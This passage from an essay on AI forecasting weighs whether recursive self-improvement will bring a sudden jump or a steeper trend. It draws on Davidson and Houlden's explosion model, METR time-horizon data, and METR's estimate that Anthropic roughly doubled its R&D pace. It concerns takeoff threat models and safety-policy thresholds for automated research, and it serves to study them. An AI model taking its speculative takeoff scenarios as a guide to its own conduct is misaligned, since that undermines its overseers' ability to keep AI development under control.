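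Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts later, when AI can do all the work of AI research. The feedback then runs through software alone, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find better algorithms. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on a parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is a different quantity from the *r* of the earlier toy model, although the critical value is again 1. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, but if it is below 1, each takes longer, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AIs get better at finding them.

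The condition follows from a simplified model. Let *C* be cumulative research effort and *S* = *C*ʳ software efficiency. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S* raised to the power 1 − 1/*r*. That exponent is positive when *r* is above 1, so growth speeds up, and negative when *r* is below 1, so growth slows. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, and at *r* = 0.8 about 19 percent more.

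| Parameter in Davidson and Houlden's model | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

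The initial speed-up can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose software efficiency used to double every eight months and automation makes progress eight times as fast, so that the next doubling takes one month. In the simplified version with *r* = 1.2, ten doublings take a little over six months. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but ten still take only about 25 months, compared with 80 at the old rate. People inside that company would find the second case dramatic, even though it doesn't meet the condition for an explosion.

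A single system need not be far ahead of its predecessor in either case. The faster case gets a little over six years ahead of the old trend, spread over many versions, and AI Impacts only counts jumps of at least ten years. These models are threshold arguments because they rely on a mechanism with an explicit critical value, but they predict a steeper slope. A break would need something extra, such as a laboratory going overnight from little AI contribution to full automation.

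### How long a task AI can finish

To see whether the slope has changed, researchers need a measure that covers several years of models. The most widely used one comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times people doing the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

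METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly tenfold a year. The post plots this pace beside the original seven-month doubling and a slowdown that returns to the seven-month rate by the end of 2026.

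After a year at the new pace, models are a year ahead of where the old trend would have put them. Whether this is a failure of continuity depends on whether forecasters had good reason to keep extending the old trend. Someone who took METR's early hint of a faster trend seriously would have been close to right, but that hint rested on six data points and was not a forecast.

The measure is too coarse to detect small jumps. In a note on its limits, METR (2026) puts the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models. At the faster pace, a factor of two is three and a half months of progress, so a model could be that far ahead of the trend without anyone being able to tell. The measure also could not register a jump equal to ten years of progress, however suddenly it happened. Ten years at this pace is about 34 doublings, which would take a model from five-hour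 tasks to tasks that need some 50 million years of human work.

There is also no single time horizon. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen, a lag of about a year and a half to two years at the faster pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update and uses longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

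This part of the record should interest proponents of sudden takeoff most. If research needs judgment, and judgment is the last of the necessary skills that AI acquires, its other skills may be far beyond human level by then. Aeroplanes, similarly, were much faster than ships before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. But nobody has shown that AI will acquire judgment all at once, and a series of models that each designed slightly better evaluations than the last would be evidence against that.

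### A step or a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most direct public test of whether AI progress departed from its earlier trend. The group took four measures of ability, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each, and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models had. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

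Soares predicted something like this in 2018, saying that new kinds of system would start on steeper curves of their own. He deserves some credit, though he also expected a system to surpass all of human knowledge in an afternoon, and no reasoning model did. On each single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the line with a break, so Epoch's data do not settle whether progress jumped or accelerated smoothly.

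An aggregate can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it each year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A forecaster who extrapolated each company separately would predict this acceleration, which extrapolating the total would miss every year.

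*Over eight months of progress in two* uses an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, represented more than eight months of progress in two months. That put it about half a year ahead of the earlier trend, a twentieth of the smallest jump AI Impacts counts. The author worried that the jump might be the start of a faster trend, which is a separate question from its size.

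Results from one new model cannot show whether progress has jumped once or sped up. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year. If a new model raises it by 5 points at once and the old pace then resumes, the index will be 10 points higher after six months, the same as if the pace had doubled. After a full year the two cases can be told apart, because the gain will be 15 points in the first and 20 in the second.

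### Inside Anthropic

Most people cannot see the later data. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

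The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the benchmark index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

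The estimate is still fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the central point.

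A doubled rate of progress changes the slope of the trend. If the rate stays exactly doubled, Anthropic's models will be one year ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead only after ten. The finding alone therefore does not support a jump prior.

It bears much more on the threshold argument, because METR also tried to estimate the cause. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the 2 units, or 40 percent of current progress. In the earlier toy model of recursive self-improvement, that corresponds to an *r* of 0.4, compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate. METR's low and high figures for the acceleration would give an *r* of about 0.2 and 0.5. These numbers are crude, but all of them are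 well below 1, the value at which the loop would sustain itself.

If METR is right, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's forecast now looks too low. They expected full automation to speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times. If half of earlier progress came from computing power, and that half did not speed up, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double. Yet METR heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet replacing them.

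Anthropic's record looks like a slow rise in AI's contribution, as Christiano described when he argued that AI of middling skill at self-improvement would come before AI that is very good at it. This is evidence against the version of the threshold argument in which AI contributes nothing until it crosses the threshold, but not against Yudkowsky's 2021 picture, in which a period of continuous change, at an unknown speed, may precede a sudden takeoff. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

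### Other laboratories

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's own capability index had risen at a constant rate. At the end of November, however, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains.

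Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep its pace, and AI would then be a major cause of gains that are no faster than before. New models might also have sped up progress between October and November. But a remark in an interview comes without a baseline, so the October measurement deserves more weight for now. If Anthropic has doubled its rate while a rival has not, the gap between them grows each year by what used to be a year's progress, which is evidence about who leads rather than about whether progress is continuous.

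OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, measures how often coding agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that AI's true task horizons are far shorter than influential forecasts imply. He is right about the current length of those horizons, since in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

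Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam uses a stricter standard, 80 percent success, over a shorter period, and finds much slower growth than the forecasts projected. Messy work seems to greatly shorten the tasks agents can manage without slowing the growth in their length. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models, as one would expect if automation arrives task by task.

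### What anyone had said beforehand

It is tempting to award these findings to one side or the other afterwards. Very few of them had a definite forecast to meet.

| Finding | Continuity default | Threshold argument |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8 percent from Christiano, but with no trend behind it | Nothing definite |
| Task lengths doubling every 3.5 months | Every seven months, unless the forecaster expected a bend | The same as the trend |
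| Anthropic's rate about doubled | A speed-up before takeoff, with no date or size | A speed-up if AI's share of research climbs slowly, none if it leaps; no date |
| Google DeepMind's rate steady | An unchanged slope | Compatible, if AI is still below the threshold |

The open view from the earlier example gave stagnation, trend and jump each a one-in-three chance every year, but it has no category for a change of slope. A forecaster has to decide how to count one, and that decision determines which view the year's evidence favours. If 2026 counts as an ordinary year at Anthropic because no model came close to a ten-year jump, it favours the example's continuity view over the open view by 0.90 to 0.33, or 2.7 to 1. If a doubled rate counts as a jump, the same year favours the open view by 0.33 to 0.02, or about 17 to 1. Neither side said in advance which rule it would use.

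Even with a written threshold, people with access to the same private data can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the company's August report treated it as not yet crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

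According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which would put METR's central estimate well above that range. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

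This forecast about the rate of progress specifies a date, a baseline and the size of the change, and it has not yet been resolved. Two years at twice the old rate would amount to four years of progress, so even Anthropic's pace would fall short if it merely continued. Both groups also said how certain results would change their forecasts. Scores above human level on day-long research tasks would hardly matter, because many of the forecasters already expected them by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18 percent, while the specialists would barely change theirs, to 20.5 percent. In November 2026, models could not design a single evaluation worth using, so they had probably not reached that point.
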